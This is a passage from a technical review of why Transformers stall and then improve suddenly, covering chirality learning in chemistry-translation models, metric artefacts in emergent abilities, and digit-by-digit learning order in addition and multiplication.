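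The 82% figure also helps to interpret the height of the plateau. Suppose that 80% of the test molecules had exactly one mark, and that the model guessed it at random and got everything else right. Exact match would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Molecules with several marks would lower exact match, but marked molecules tend to have longer strings, so they probably made up less than 80% of the molecules, which would raise it. Still, a plateau near 60% is roughly what one would expect if the model was guessing.

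The fourth check addresses rarity most directly. Yoshikai and colleagues write that the slow learning of the marks "holds true considering character frequencies". The supplementary plots in the preprint, *Difficulty in learning chirality for Transformer fed with SMILES* (Yoshikai, Mizuno and colleagues, 2023), show each character's teacher-forced accuracy against its frequency in the validation strings, at different points in training. The reader compares "@" and "@@" by eye with nearby characters on the plot. The researchers did not correct the curves for frequency or fit a trend from which to measure how far the marks fall short.

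In the plots, the two chirality marks have lower accuracy than characters of similar frequency, so frequency alone does not explain accuracy. The comparison is rough because the vocabulary is small and few characters are about as common as the marks. Those characters may also be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to chirality. A closing square bracket, for example, is at least as common as the two marks combined, since every mark sits inside brackets, but the grammar of SMILES makes it almost entirely predictable. The plots therefore do not establish that chirality is the reason for the remaining gap.

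A rough estimate of exposures supports the same conclusion. At about 400 molecules per step, the model had trained on some four million molecules by step 10,000, when the plateau began, and most of them probably contained at least one mark. So the marks resemble token C, the common but hard-to-learn token in the earlier example of the frequency confound. Plotting every character against its exposure count would test this properly, provided that exposures to different characters are comparable.

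The backslash "\\" was also slow to improve. It helps to describe geometrical isomers, molecules that differ in which side of a double bond their parts lie on. Yoshikai and colleagues take its slow progress as a sign that the model has difficulty with spatial arrangement in general. But the backslash is only about a hundredth as common as the chirality marks, so rarity could equally be the cause. None of the four checks separates the two explanations for this symbol.

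### Pre-layer normalisation

Besides enriching the data, the researchers tried three changes to the training method or the model. Replacing the Adam optimiser with its variant AdamW made no significant difference. He normal initialisation, a different way of drawing the initial weights, slowed learning so much that they stopped after five runs. The third change, pre-layer normalisation, helped.

Each Transformer layer contains sub-layers that compute updates to the numbers representing each token. A residual connection adds each update to the old numbers. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers on a standard scale. For a list of numbers v with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes γ(v − μ)/σ + β, where the model learns γ and β.

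The designs differ in where this normalisation happens. If x is the input to a sub-layer and F is the computation inside it, the two versions are:

- Post-layer normalisation, the original design: new x = LayerNorm(x + F(x))
- Pre-layer normalisation: new x = x + F(LayerNorm(x))

In the original design, every sub-layer rescales the whole sum. With pre-layer normalisation, x passes through unchanged, and the model normalises only the copy that goes into F. This creates a direct path of additions from the bottom of the network to the top, with one more normalisation just before the final prediction.

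This matters for training because a model learns from gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, credit pre-layer normalisation to earlier work and analyse why it helps. They prove that, in the original design, the expected gradients near the output are large when training starts, so large updates make training unstable. The usual remedy is a warm-up period, in which updates start very small and gradually grow. Removing the warm-up cut the original design's score on a German-to-English translation task from about 34 to 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. With pre-layer normalisation, the gradients are well behaved from the start and the loss falls faster.

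In the chemistry experiments, pre-layer normalisation significantly reduced the time models took to reach 70% and 95% exact match. It also made the training curves much more consistent across 14 sets of initial weights. Accuracy on every token improved sooner, but in the run that the researchers analysed character by character, "@" and "@@" still lagged behind the other tokens.

Pre-layer normalisation made the model learn faster in general, but it had much less effect on how difficult chirality is compared with everything else. If the chirality marks had been slow only because the original design trained poorly, they should have caught up with the other characters once training improved. A general improvement in training also should not have removed the long stall if chirality had been the only problem. Most plausibly, the model learns chirality late under either design, and the original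 design sometimes turns that delay into a plateau.

Both designs used the same training data, so the frequency of "@" and "@@" tokens cannot explain why one design stalled and the other did not. Frequency could still partly explain the lag that remained under pre-layer normalisation.

It is less clear why pre-layer normalisation shortened the plateau. Yoshikai and colleagues attribute its benefit to preventing gradients from vanishing in the lower layers. Xiong and colleagues instead emphasise large gradients near the output, and their theory describes the model at the start of training. The chemistry models already had a 4,000-step warm-up, and their plateaus began thousands of steps after it ended. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect faster training overall but does not directly explain how a model gets stuck on one rule at step 10,000.

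### Other data and another notation

Sampling molecules by string length is unusual, so the researchers also trained four models on randomly sampled molecules. Some of these models also stalled, so the plateau did not depend on the unusual mix of lengths.

An earlier experiment by a different group had found the same weakness. In *Transformer-CNN*, Karpov, Godin and Tetko (2020) trained a Transformer to convert SMILES strings to canonical form, using molecules from another database, ChEMBL. The model got 83.6% of 500,000 computer-generated test strings right. It got only 37.2% of the 77,472 strings containing "@" right, compared with about 92% of the rest (calculated from their counts). Strings with "@" made up 15% of the test and 59% of the failures.

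Their model split strings into single characters, so "@@" was two tokens instead of one. The difficulty therefore also occurs when "@" and "@@" are not separate vocabulary entries. Karpov and colleagues also report 73.9% accuracy on strings with "/" or "\\", the symbols for geometrical isomers. The model handled these strings much better than those with "@", although they were less common in the test. If the training data had similar proportions, rarity would predict the opposite. The comparison does not control for length or complexity, though, and strings with "@" may be harder in other ways.

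Yoshikai and colleagues also changed the input notation, training five models to translate InChI (International Chemical Identifier) into canonical SMILES. InChI is another text notation for molecules. It records chirality in a separate part of the string, with a "+" or "−" attached to the number of each chiral atom. Since InChI strings are longer, one pass through the data took about 185,000 steps, and training could last up to 200,000. Plateaus occurred again, and the researchers again used character-level diagnostics to trace them to "@" and "@@". Pre-layer normalisation also relieved the problem in these models.

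The InChI experiment shows that the way randomised SMILES presents chirality in the input is not the cause of the trouble. It does not support the broader conclusion of Yoshikai and colleagues that the findings reflect an innate property of the Transformer instead of a problem specific to SMILES. The models still had to write canonical SMILES, with the same two marks and the same dependence on atom order, so a difficulty in producing SMILES would have appeared in both tasks. All the models were also Transformers. To show that the weakness is specific to this architecture, the researchers would have needed to train another kind of model, such as a recurrent network, on the same data and compare its accuracy on the marks.

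### Handedness or atom order

To write the correct mark, the model has to combine the molecule's handedness with the order in which the canonical string will list the neighbours. A mistake about either can turn "@" into "@@", so a wrong mark does not necessarily mean that the model has failed to represent the handedness.

In the chirality-only failures, the model wrote all the atoms in the right canonical order. It could do that one atom at a time, using what it had already written, but it had to choose an atom's chirality mark before writing most of that atom's neighbours. A model may therefore be able to produce the canonical order but unable to use it in advance to choose the mark.

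Swapping two neighbours switches the symbol between "@" and "@@", which could help explain why progress was so abrupt. If a model has determined the order of the four neighbours except for which of two comes first, and both orders are equally likely, it still has only a 50% chance of choosing the right symbol. A model could therefore learn most of the calculation without any gain in accuracy, then improve suddenly when it learned the rest, whereas on many other tasks partial knowledge gives partial improvement. Yoshikai and colleagues did not test this explanation. It would account for a flat accuracy curve near chance, but not for why some initial weights avoid the plateau.

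Limited capacity could also explain the plateau, but Li and colleagues later found a plateau followed by a jump in every model variant they tested, so capacity is unlikely to be the whole cause. Training a simple classifier on the encoder's output during the plateau would separate handedness from atom order more directly. Chemists also label chiral centres R or S, and these labels do not depend on how a string lists the atoms. If the classifier could recover them while the decoder was still guessing between "@" and "@@", the encoder's output would already contain information about handedness, and the problem would lie in writing the mark. If it could not, the problem would probably lie in the encoder.

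## The chirality jump re-examined in 2026

The 2024 experiments traced the plateau to "@" and "@@", the two marks for a molecule's handedness, but didn't cover what changes inside a model when it recovers. To find out, Li and colleagues, including all four of the 2024 paper's authors, trained a new family of models on the same translation task. They saved checkpoints every 500 steps around the jump, whereas the earlier study measured exact match every 2,000 steps.

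### The Pan-CORE models

The new models, called Pan-CORE, have an eight-layer encoder and an eight-layer decoder with a bottleneck between them. The encoder compresses the input string into a list of 512 numbers, and the decoder generates the canonical SMILES string from that list. In the 2024 models, the decoder had access to the encoder's output for every input token.

The training data combined about 100 million molecules from ZINC20, a database of purchasable compounds, with about 118 million from PubChem, a more varied collection. Training ran for 700,000 steps of 2,048 strings each. The researchers tested the models on 2,000 strings from each of five groups, sorted by source and length. Most of their analysis concerns the ZINC and PubChem strings of up to 100 tokens.

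They trained three variants, and all three stalled and then jumped. The table gives the checkpoints that the researchers chose as "before" and "after".

| Variant | Parameters | Before the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (older components) | 51.5 million | Step 117,000 | Step 131,000 |
| Add-once (newer components) | 56.0 million | Step 39,000 | Step 48,000 |
| Cross-attention (newer components, stronger link to the decoder) | 83.3 million | Step 29,500 | Step 35,500 |

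The detailed results below are for the add-once variant unless stated otherwise.

### Why an accuracy of 0.4 to 0.5 is close to a coin toss

Most tokens quickly reached high accuracy, but accuracy on "@" and "@@" stayed near 0.4 to 0.5 for over 30,000 steps, then rose abruptly. Random guessing over the whole vocabulary would give an accuracy below 0.01, so the model had learned where a mark belongs but not how to choose between the two.

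Perplexity supports this reading. It is 2 for a fair coin flip and 1 for complete certainty, and its average at the positions of the marks fell from about 1.7 to 1.1 during the jump. If the model assigned all the probability to the two marks, 1.7 would correspond to a split of about 78 to 22 and 1.1 to about 98 to 2. The measured values are averages over many positions, some more evenly split than others.

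A well-calibrated model that gives one option 78% probability and the other 22% should be right 78% of the time. Accuracy during the plateau was closer to 50%, so the model's preferences were mostly uninformative.

The share of these positions where "@" and "@@" were the model's top two candidates fell during the jump but stayed fairly high, because a model that gives "@" a probability of 98% can still rank "@@" second. A high share means the model has narrowed the choice to the two marks, and perplexity measures how firmly it has chosen between them.

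The scores on whole strings are consistent with this. Of the 1,519 short ZINC test strings with a chirality mark, the model translated 45.5% correctly at step 39,000. Nearly all the failures came from choosing the wrong mark, since accuracy rises to 98.7% when the marks are ignored (calculated from the published counts).

### The symbols for double bonds

Accuracy on "/" and "\\", which describe the arrangement of groups around a double bond, rose smoothly from the start. In 2024, Yoshikai and colleagues found slow progress on "\\", which could have reflected either its rarity or a general difficulty with spatial arrangement. Accuracy can rise both slowly and smoothly, so the findings don't conflict, but the lack of a plateau makes rarity the more likely explanation for the 2024 curve.

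A Pan-CORE training step also covers about five times as many strings as a step in the 2024 study, so by about step 16,000 a Pan-CORE model has trained on as many strings as a 2024 model did in its entire run. If models learned "\\" slowly only because it was rare, their accuracy on it should improve in far fewer Pan-CORE steps. Plotting both studies' curves against exposure count would test this.

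Rarity can't explain the chirality plateau in the same way. By step 39,000, the add-once model had trained on roughly 20 million short ZINC strings with a chirality mark and still could not choose between the two marks. Exposure alone also doesn't determine when the jump happens, because all three variants followed the same data schedule and the baseline needed about four times as many steps as the cross-attention variant to reach it.

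Li and colleagues suggest that the double-bond symbols are easier because they follow a local rule. In "C/C=C\\C", the model has to relate two symbols on either side of one double bond, whereas a chirality mark can depend on four neighbours that are far apart in the string. This is plausible, but they wrongly say that the chirality constraints follow the CIP (Cahn–Ingold–Prelog) priority rules. Those rules determine the labels R and S, not the choice between "@" and "@@".

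### A jump hidden by the average

Overall accuracy on short PubChem strings showed no dramatic jump because only 368 of the 2,000 PubChem test strings had a chirality mark, compared with 1,519 of the 2,000 from ZINC. Accuracy on the marked strings alone did show the jump.

| Short test strings | Number | Exact match at step 39,000 | Exact match at step 48,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC, all | 2,000 | 58.3% | 93.5% |
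| ZINC, with a mark | 1,519 | 45.5% | 91.7% |
| ZINC, without a mark | 481 | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| PubChem, all | 2,000 | 81.5% | 89.1% |
| PubChem, with a mark | 368 | 43.2% | 75.5% |
| PubChem, without a mark | 1,632 | 90.1% | 92.1% |

A gain of 32 points on the marked PubChem strings added only about six points to the total, because those strings made up 18% of the test. Scores on the unmarked strings barely changed, so the jump was not a general improvement in translation.

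### Could the scoring have produced the jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that exact match can make gradual progress across models of different sizes look sudden. The Pan-CORE jump occurred during the training of a single model, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints.

Scoring each mark separately avoids this problem but not a second one that Schaeffer and colleagues raise. Each token still counts as right or wrong, however close the probabilities were. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading, which checks only whether the correct option ranks first. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, the jumps they had examined on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

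A choice between two symbols is especially prone to this effect. Suppose a model gives the correct symbol a probability of 49% at half the positions and 51% at the other half, so its accuracy is 50%. If every probability rises by two percentage points, accuracy rises to 100%, while average surprisal falls only from 1.00 bits to 0.94. A sudden rise in per-token accuracy may therefore be an artefact.

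Continuous measures are a better test, and in Pan-CORE they changed sharply too. Training and test loss both dropped at the jump, as training loss had in the 2024 study. Perplexity at the marks fell to 1.1, but in the example above it would have stayed close to 2. Neither measure is ideal, because the loss averages over all tokens and perplexity ignores which answer is right. But a model that is both confident at the marks and usually right must be giving the correct marks high probabilities. The scoring objection therefore fails here, though a curve of surprisal on the marks alone would show this more directly.

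Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that too few measurements can make a gradual change look abrupt. Li and colleagues had about 18 checkpoint intervals between steps 39,000 and 48,000, so the rise is well resolved. It is steep compared with the plateau, but it took 9,000 steps and about 18 million strings, so their word for it, "discontinuous", is too strong.

Other researchers have found sudden changes that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked language models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. The Brier score result is a strong reply to the claim that such jumps come from the choice of metric, because switching to that continuous score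 had removed the jumps in LaMDA.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different random seeds. It replaced exact match with the largest loss on any token of the answer, which can't jump unless the loss on some token does. The models still fell into separate clusters. That resembles the 2024 chemistry runs, in which only some initial weights led to a long stall.

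*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics changed abruptly in the same short period of training. The ordinary loss curve showed nothing unusual, so anyone tracking only the loss could easily have missed the change.

Some of the evidence against the objection is weaker. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation under BLEU, which gives partial credit for matching phrases. But Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show that BLEU can fall sharply when the per-token error rate rises slightly, so a metric that gives partial credit is not necessarily smooth.

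The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" in the 2023 title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some sudden abilities may be real. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They also warn that a model's behaviour and its internal mechanisms need not change at the same time.

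### Looking inside a plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) show how to compare a learning curve with a model's internals. They trained a one-layer Transformer to read 16 numbers and write 16 outputs. The first output copies the first number, and each later one is the sum of two neighbouring numbers modulo 17. The model soon learned the first output, while its accuracy on the others stayed low and then suddenly improved.

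To solve the task, the model has to attend to the right inputs. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on those inputs rose gradually, starting well before the loss dropped. Strengthening this attention during training made the model learn faster, and weakening it prolonged the plateau. When they gave a new model the finished attention pattern from the start, the plateau disappeared. These interventions are good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck, at least in this small model.

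Li and colleagues also found that a few attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer, began to focus much more on the chirality marks during the jump. These heads were in the last two layers of the encoder, while attention in the decoder hardly changed. The encoder's internal vectors for the marks also shrank just before the jump and then grew rapidly, whereas those for other tokens grew steadily. The timing links these changes to the jump but does not show that they caused it.

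### Swapping encoders and decoders

A more direct test combined the encoder from one side of the jump with the decoder from the other. The table gives exact-match accuracy on the short ZINC strings that contain a chirality mark.

| Variant | Both old | Old encoder, new decoder | New encoder, old decoder | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.7% | 52.8% | 80.3% | 93.5% |
| Add-once | 45.5% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 91.7% |
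| Cross-attention | 47.7% | 51.2% | 71.0% | 90.7% |

In the add-once model, the new encoder alone produced 21 of the 46 points gained in the jump, and the new decoder alone produced three. The old decoder could already use some of the new information, so the change was mainly in the encoder, as Li and colleagues conclude. But nearly half of the gain appeared only when both parts were new, so the decoder had to adapt too.

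The result was weaker on PubChem. Replacing only the encoder raised exact match on the marked strings from 43.2% to 50.3%, far short of the 75.5% reached by replacing both parts. Li and colleagues attribute this to longer and more varied molecules, but the published counts point more specifically to the mismatched parts making more mistakes outside the marks. With the marks ignored, exact match fell from 84.8% to 76.9%.

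Those extra mistakes hide part of the improvement. Among PubChem strings with no errors outside the marks, the share with correct marks rose from 51% to 65% with the new encoder, and to 86% with both parts new. By this measure, the encoder accounts for about 42% of the PubChem gain and 49% of the ZINC gain, so the two datasets agree fairly well. For PubChem strings of more than 200 tokens, accuracy stayed below 4% with both parts new, so we can learn little about them from swaps at these checkpoints.

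The swaps only partly answer the earlier question of whether models struggle with handedness or with the order of the atoms. The new decoder got little useful information about the marks from the old encoder, which suggests that the problem lay in the encoder's output. But the encoder may have failed either to represent the molecule's handedness or to relate it to the canonical order. The bottleneck may also force the Pan-CORE encoder to do work that the decoder could do in the 2024 models, so the change might occur in a different part of those models.

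### Removing three attention heads

Li and colleagues then disabled the three heads whose attention to the marks had changed most. In the fully trained model, this cut exact match on the marked ZINC strings from 99.9% to 75.7%. Their text gives the fall as 0.9997 to 0.8155, but their table shows that 0.8155 is the accuracy on all short ZINC strings, including those without marks. Disabling three random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

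Removing the three chirality heads at step 39,000 changed exact match by less than one point, but removing them at step 48,000 lowered it from 91.7% to 75.8%. The heads therefore became important during the jump. In the final model, removing any one of them lowered exact match by at most 1.2 points, so the other two could largely compensate. Even with all three removed, the model did much better than it had during the plateau, so other parts of the network must also help to choose the marks.

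On short ZINC strings, removing the three chirality heads damaged little besides the chirality marks: 98.6% of the marked strings that failed were otherwise correct. The damage was less specific on long strings. For PubChem strings of 201 to 300 tokens, removing the chirality heads cut overall exact match from 91% to 18%, and removing the random heads cut it to 42%. The three heads are specialised for chirality in short molecules, but they or their layers also have other functions in long ones.

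These tests identify heads that the model uses after the jump, but they don't show that the formation of those heads ended the plateau. An intervention like Gopalani and Hu's, which strengthened the relevant attention during training, would test that.

### Was the model too small?

Li and colleagues argue that capacity alone does not explain the plateau, because all three variants showed it. However, all three have the same width of 512 and the same number of layers, so the comparison does not test whether a wider or deeper model would avoid the plateau. The largest variant has 1.6 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the variants differ mainly in how they encode positions, combine information and pass it to the decoder.

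A better argument is that each model eventually learned the task. By the end of training, all three translated more than 99.9% of the short ZINC strings correctly, with the same number of parameters as during the plateau. They were therefore large enough to represent a solution during the plateau, and the difficulty was in finding one.

Size could still affect how long that search takes. The add-once variant has only 9% more parameters than the baseline but jumped about 80,000 steps earlier, which suggests its design mattered more than its size. But Li and colleagues report only one run of each variant, and in 2024 identical models with different initial weights jumped tens of thousands of steps apart. Separating the effects of size, design and chance would require training models of several widths and depths, each from several sets of initial weights.

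## Addition and multiplication: accuracy digit by digit

The chemistry experiments left some doubt about the role of frequency, because few characters were about as common as "@" and "@@". Arithmetic mostly avoids this problem. When a model adds random numbers, nearly every digit of the answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so guessing is right 10% of the time at those positions. The positions differ in how much calculation they need. Researchers also know the exact rule: add the digits in a column to the carry from the right, write the last digit of the total and carry the rest. So they can sort problems by the steps they require.

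A few positions are exceptions. The table shows how often a model would be right if it always wrote the most common digit, assuming random operands and answers zero-padded to a fixed length.

| Digit of the answer | Most common value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any digit of a sum except the first | None | 10% |
| First digit of a sum of two five-digit numbers | 0 | 50% |
| First digit of a sum of four three-digit numbers | 1 or 2 | 46% |
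| Last digit of a product | 0 | 27% |
| First digit of a product of two four-digit numbers | 0 | 33% |

A model can thus do fairly well on the first digit before it has learned any arithmetic.

### Plain columns, carries and cascades

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. The model wrote a six-digit answer from left to right. They plotted the loss on each digit separately and found that the curves fell at different times. The model learned the first digit, which is always 0 or 1, much sooner than the others. Loss on the units digit, which never depends on a carry, also fell quickly once the model had learned to calculate it.

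They then split the problems into three kinds. In plain addition, no carry enters the column. In carrying, the column to the right produces a carry of its own. In a cascade, the column to the right adds up to 9 and passes on a carry from further right. In 445 + 555, for example, the carry from the units passes through both other columns to give 1000.

On the middle digits, loss fell sooner for plain addition than for carrying. Quirke and Barez expected this because a model must add the column correctly before it can use a carry. But frequency would also produce a lag, since a carry enters the tens column only 45% of the time. A model that has learned the column sum but nothing about the carry does best by giving 55% probability to the digit without a carry and 45% to the digit with one. Its top choice would then be right in every plain column and wrong in every carrying column, even though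 it has learned no more about one than the other. Its loss would differ much less, at 0.6 against 0.8, so loss curves are safer than accuracy curves for this comparison.

The trained model could do short carry cascades such as 45 + 55 but was unreliable on longer ones such as 445 + 555. When it writes a middle digit, its three heads attend only to that digit's column and the two columns to its right, which suggests that it fails on longer cascades because it can't detect carries from further away. Quirke and Barez checked the heads' roles by replacing each head's output with its average. Disabling one head this way raised the loss on plain addition from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

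Two of Quirke and Barez's results fit this account less well. The tens digit had the highest final loss, 0.046, which was more than the other five digits combined. But no cascade can reach that digit, because only one column lies to its right. Average loss was also lower on cascade problems (under 0.001) than on plain addition (0.021). They discount the second result because the categories differ in frequency, but rarity would make a category's average noisier without lowering it. A more likely explanation is that the cascade category consisted mostly of short cascades, since the evidence that long ones fail comes from problems chosen to contain them.

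### How rare cascades are

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and 10 add up to exactly 9. If the digits are random, a column therefore starts a carry with probability 0.45 and passes on an incoming carry with probability 0.1. A carry starts in a given column and passes through the next k columns with probability 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ.

| Columns passed through (k) | Probability from a given column | Five-digit sums with at least one such carry |
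|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 95% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 1.35% |
| 3 | 0.045% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |

Some kinds of problem are rarer than others, even if the digits in the answer are equally common. Quirke and Barez trained their model on about 1.8 million sums. If these had been purely random, about 1,600 would have contained a carry that passed through three or more columns, and about 80 would have contained one that passed through four.

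They added extra cascades to the training data for this reason. In the enriched data, 61% of cases were plain addition, 33% carrying and 6% cascades. These are probably shares of columns rather than whole sums, since only about 5% of random five-digit sums have no carry. In random data, the shares of columns would be about 61%, 36% and 3%, which suggests that the enrichment roughly doubled the share of cascades. Long cascades could still have been very rare, so the model's failure on them may be due to their rarity as well as its three-column view.

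In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) controlled for the number of carries instead. In random three-digit addition, about 17% of sums have no carry and 14% have three. They built a training set of 10,000 sums with about 2,500 for each number of carries, and also included more sums of short numbers. Balancing the data improved accuracy, but this method does not balance cascades. For example, 999 + 999 has three carries, but each column would produce a carry even without one from the previous column.

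*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), a follow-up to Quirke and Barez's work, trained 46 small models on data enriched with such edge cases. Of these, 29 exceeded 99.99% accuracy on problems of up to 13 digits. They worked from left to right, tracking which carries were still uncertain and resolving them step by step. A model can therefore handle long cascades even when it writes the highest digit first.

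### Addition from the top digit down

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Transformer with about 10.6 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, whereas people learn to add from the units upwards. When it wrote its answers in the usual order, it learned the tens at about step 25,000 and the units at about step 40,000.

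The 46% baseline gives the thousands digit an advantage, but it can't explain the order in which models learn the other three digits, which are all evenly distributed. The build-up of errors in free generation can't explain the order either. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to write the answer backwards, from units to thousands, and these models still learned the thousands digit first. So did models that wrote the digits in either of two scrambled orders.

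The model's wrong answers also moved closer to the right ones. Early in training they were often off by hundreds, but by about step 60,000 most of the remaining wrong answers were off by no more than about 20.

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by what a model can learn from one input digit at a time. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A large hundreds digit in one of the four numbers makes a large thousands digit in the answer more likely. No single input digit gives any information about the other digits of the answer, because the remaining numbers are random and make every value of those digits equally likely.

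Once the model knows the carry out of a column, a single digit in that column can narrow down the answer digit. If there is no carry, the column's total is at most 9, so if one of the digits being added is 7, the answer digit must be 7, 8 or 9. On this account, learning the thousands digit gives the model an estimate of the carry out of the hundreds column. That makes the hundreds digit learnable, and so on down to the units.

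Training loss fell sharply at the points where the mutual information in the model's predictions reached the level in the data. This is weaker support than it seems, because any model that learns to predict a digit correctly will match the data's mutual information at the same time, whatever caused it to learn.

The researchers' interventions are better evidence. Except in the last row, the models in the table wrote their answers backwards.

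| Change to training | Effect on the other digits |
|---|---|
| Replace the thousands digit with a random one | Hundreds, tens and units stay near 90% error, the level of guessing |
| Keep the correct thousands digit but give no training signal for it | Same |
| Replace the hundreds digit with a random one | Tens error stays above 20%; the model never learns the units |
| Replace the tens digit with a random one | The model still learns the units |
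| Replace the hundreds digit, with answers in the usual order | The model learns the tens at about step 125,000 and the units at about step 200,000 |

In the second row, removing the training signal for one digit prevented the model from learning the other three in 800,000 steps, even though the data contained no errors. Learning the top digit evidently helps the model learn the rest. But the fourth row does not fit a strict chain in which each digit depends on the one above it, and in the usual order a random hundreds digit only slowed learning by a factor of about five.

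The pattern held for other random seeds, for models with 20 and 100 million parameters, and for Pythia-1B, a language model fine-tuned on the task. It was less regular in other designs. With two alternative ways of encoding position, models that wrote the answer backwards had not learned the units even after two million steps. Another variant, which lets each token attend in both directions over the text so far, eventually did better on the units than on the tens.

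Other experiments have found a different order. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer Transformer to add two five-digit numbers and found that loss fell fastest on the units digit and more slowly on higher digits. The number of operands does not fully explain the disagreement, because Zhao and colleagues found that their model learned the highest digit first even when adding only two numbers. The experiments also differ in model depth, number length and metric, since Qiu, Li and colleagues measured training loss while Zhao and colleagues measured errors in generated answers. Learning the highest digit first is therefore a well-replicated result for one kind of model, but not a general property of Transformers.

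### Multiplication from both ends

Zhao and colleagues also trained models to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The models learned the units digit early, while also learning from the most significant digit down to the third digit from the right. The last digits they learned were therefore close to the units end. Reordering the output digits did not change this pattern.

The scoring method may account for part of the pattern at the highest positions. The error measure pads short answers with zeros on the left, and the training numbers were equally likely to have any length from 1 to 40 digits. If the test numbers had the same mix of lengths, the 41st position would be a padding zero in about 98% of answers, and a middle position would be one in about half. A model could then score well on the highest positions just by getting the length right. The mutual-information analysis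 also shows early learning at both ends, and it uses only "eligible" examples for each position. If "eligible" means that the answer is long enough to have a digit there, padding is not the whole explanation.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar pattern with fixed-length numbers. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, they trained a one-layer model to multiply five-digit numbers by one digit. It learned the units digit, which needs no carry, and the top digit, which consists only of a carry, well before the four in between. They also sorted the problems by the steps required and found that the model first learned single-digit products that produce no carry, then products that produce one, then how to add a carry, and finally how to add a carry and pass on another.

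When both numbers have several digits, the middle digits of the product are harder because they depend on more single-digit products and receive large carries. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand involves 16 single-digit products in eight columns, which contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 products from the units upwards. In 2024, Qiu and colleagues tested a one-layer model on pairs of five-digit numbers and found that its exact-match accuracy was zero. It got 100% of units digits, 33% of tens digits and 91% of first digits right, but only about 10% of the middle digits, which is no better than guessing.

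*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) tracks the loss on each digit as a two-layer model was trained to multiply four-digit numbers, writing the units first. The model soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third-lowest, but it never learned the other four. A 12-layer model got stuck in the same way.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, used the opposite output order, with the highest digit first, and also found that the model learned the outer digits first and the middle ones last. This agreement suggests that the order of learning depends more on the calculation behind each digit than on when the model writes it. They also adjusted their training data so that problems with few and many carries were all well represented, which makes a shortage of carries an unlikely reason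 for the middle digits being learned last.

Their models did learn the middle digits when the researchers put a space between digits. Three runs with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78% exact match, while a single run without spaces reached 1%. Since the arithmetic was the same in both formats, a flat curve on the middle digits shows that a particular training set-up failed and doesn't show that a small Transformer can't learn those digits.

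### Writing the answer backwards

A model that writes the highest digit first has to account for every carry that could reach it. In the sum 4445 + 5555, for example, the first digit depends on the units. If the model writes the units first, each digit depends only on two input digits and one carry, which it can compute from the previous column. *RevOrder* (2024) points out that this holds for numbers of any length.

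Lee and colleagues tested whether reversing the answer's digits helps a model add two numbers of up to three digits each. With the digits in the usual order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With the digits reversed, accuracy rose abruptly at around 2,500 examples and reached nearly 100%.

Zhao and colleagues used the same type of model and found that the usual order was faster. The two results conflict less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues varied the number of training examples and measured final accuracy, while Zhao and colleagues gave both versions a million examples and counted the steps each took. Zhao and colleagues also used a harder task, with four numbers instead of two.

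The mutual-information account suggests why the usual order might be quicker. Under teacher forcing, a model predicting the units digit already has the correct tens digit in its input. It can compare that digit with the tens column and infer the carry out of the units column. According to Zhao and colleagues, this information makes the units digit learnable. A model that writes the units first lacks it. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

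The benefit of reversal is clearer for multiplication by one digit. In the 2024 experiments by Qiu and colleagues, it raised exact match from 89.8% to 99.3% for a model with three attention heads. For pairs of five-digit numbers, reversal alone left accuracy at zero. A deeper model trained on a larger share of easy problems reached 64.9% with answers in the usual order and 99.9% with reversed answers. Without the easy problems, the deeper model reached only 8.7% with reversed answers.

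Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that reversing the digit order cut a deeper model's division accuracy from 65.1% to 30.1%. Long division starts with the highest digit, and each step needs the remainder from the one before, so the usual order already suits the calculation.

### From learning order to algorithm

A model may learn digits in a different order from the one in which it calculates them. A model that learned the thousands digit first could have learned to estimate the size of the sum, or it could have learned an exact rule that is easier for the leading digits. Zhao and colleagues describe their analysis as a black-box one that does not identify the mechanism.

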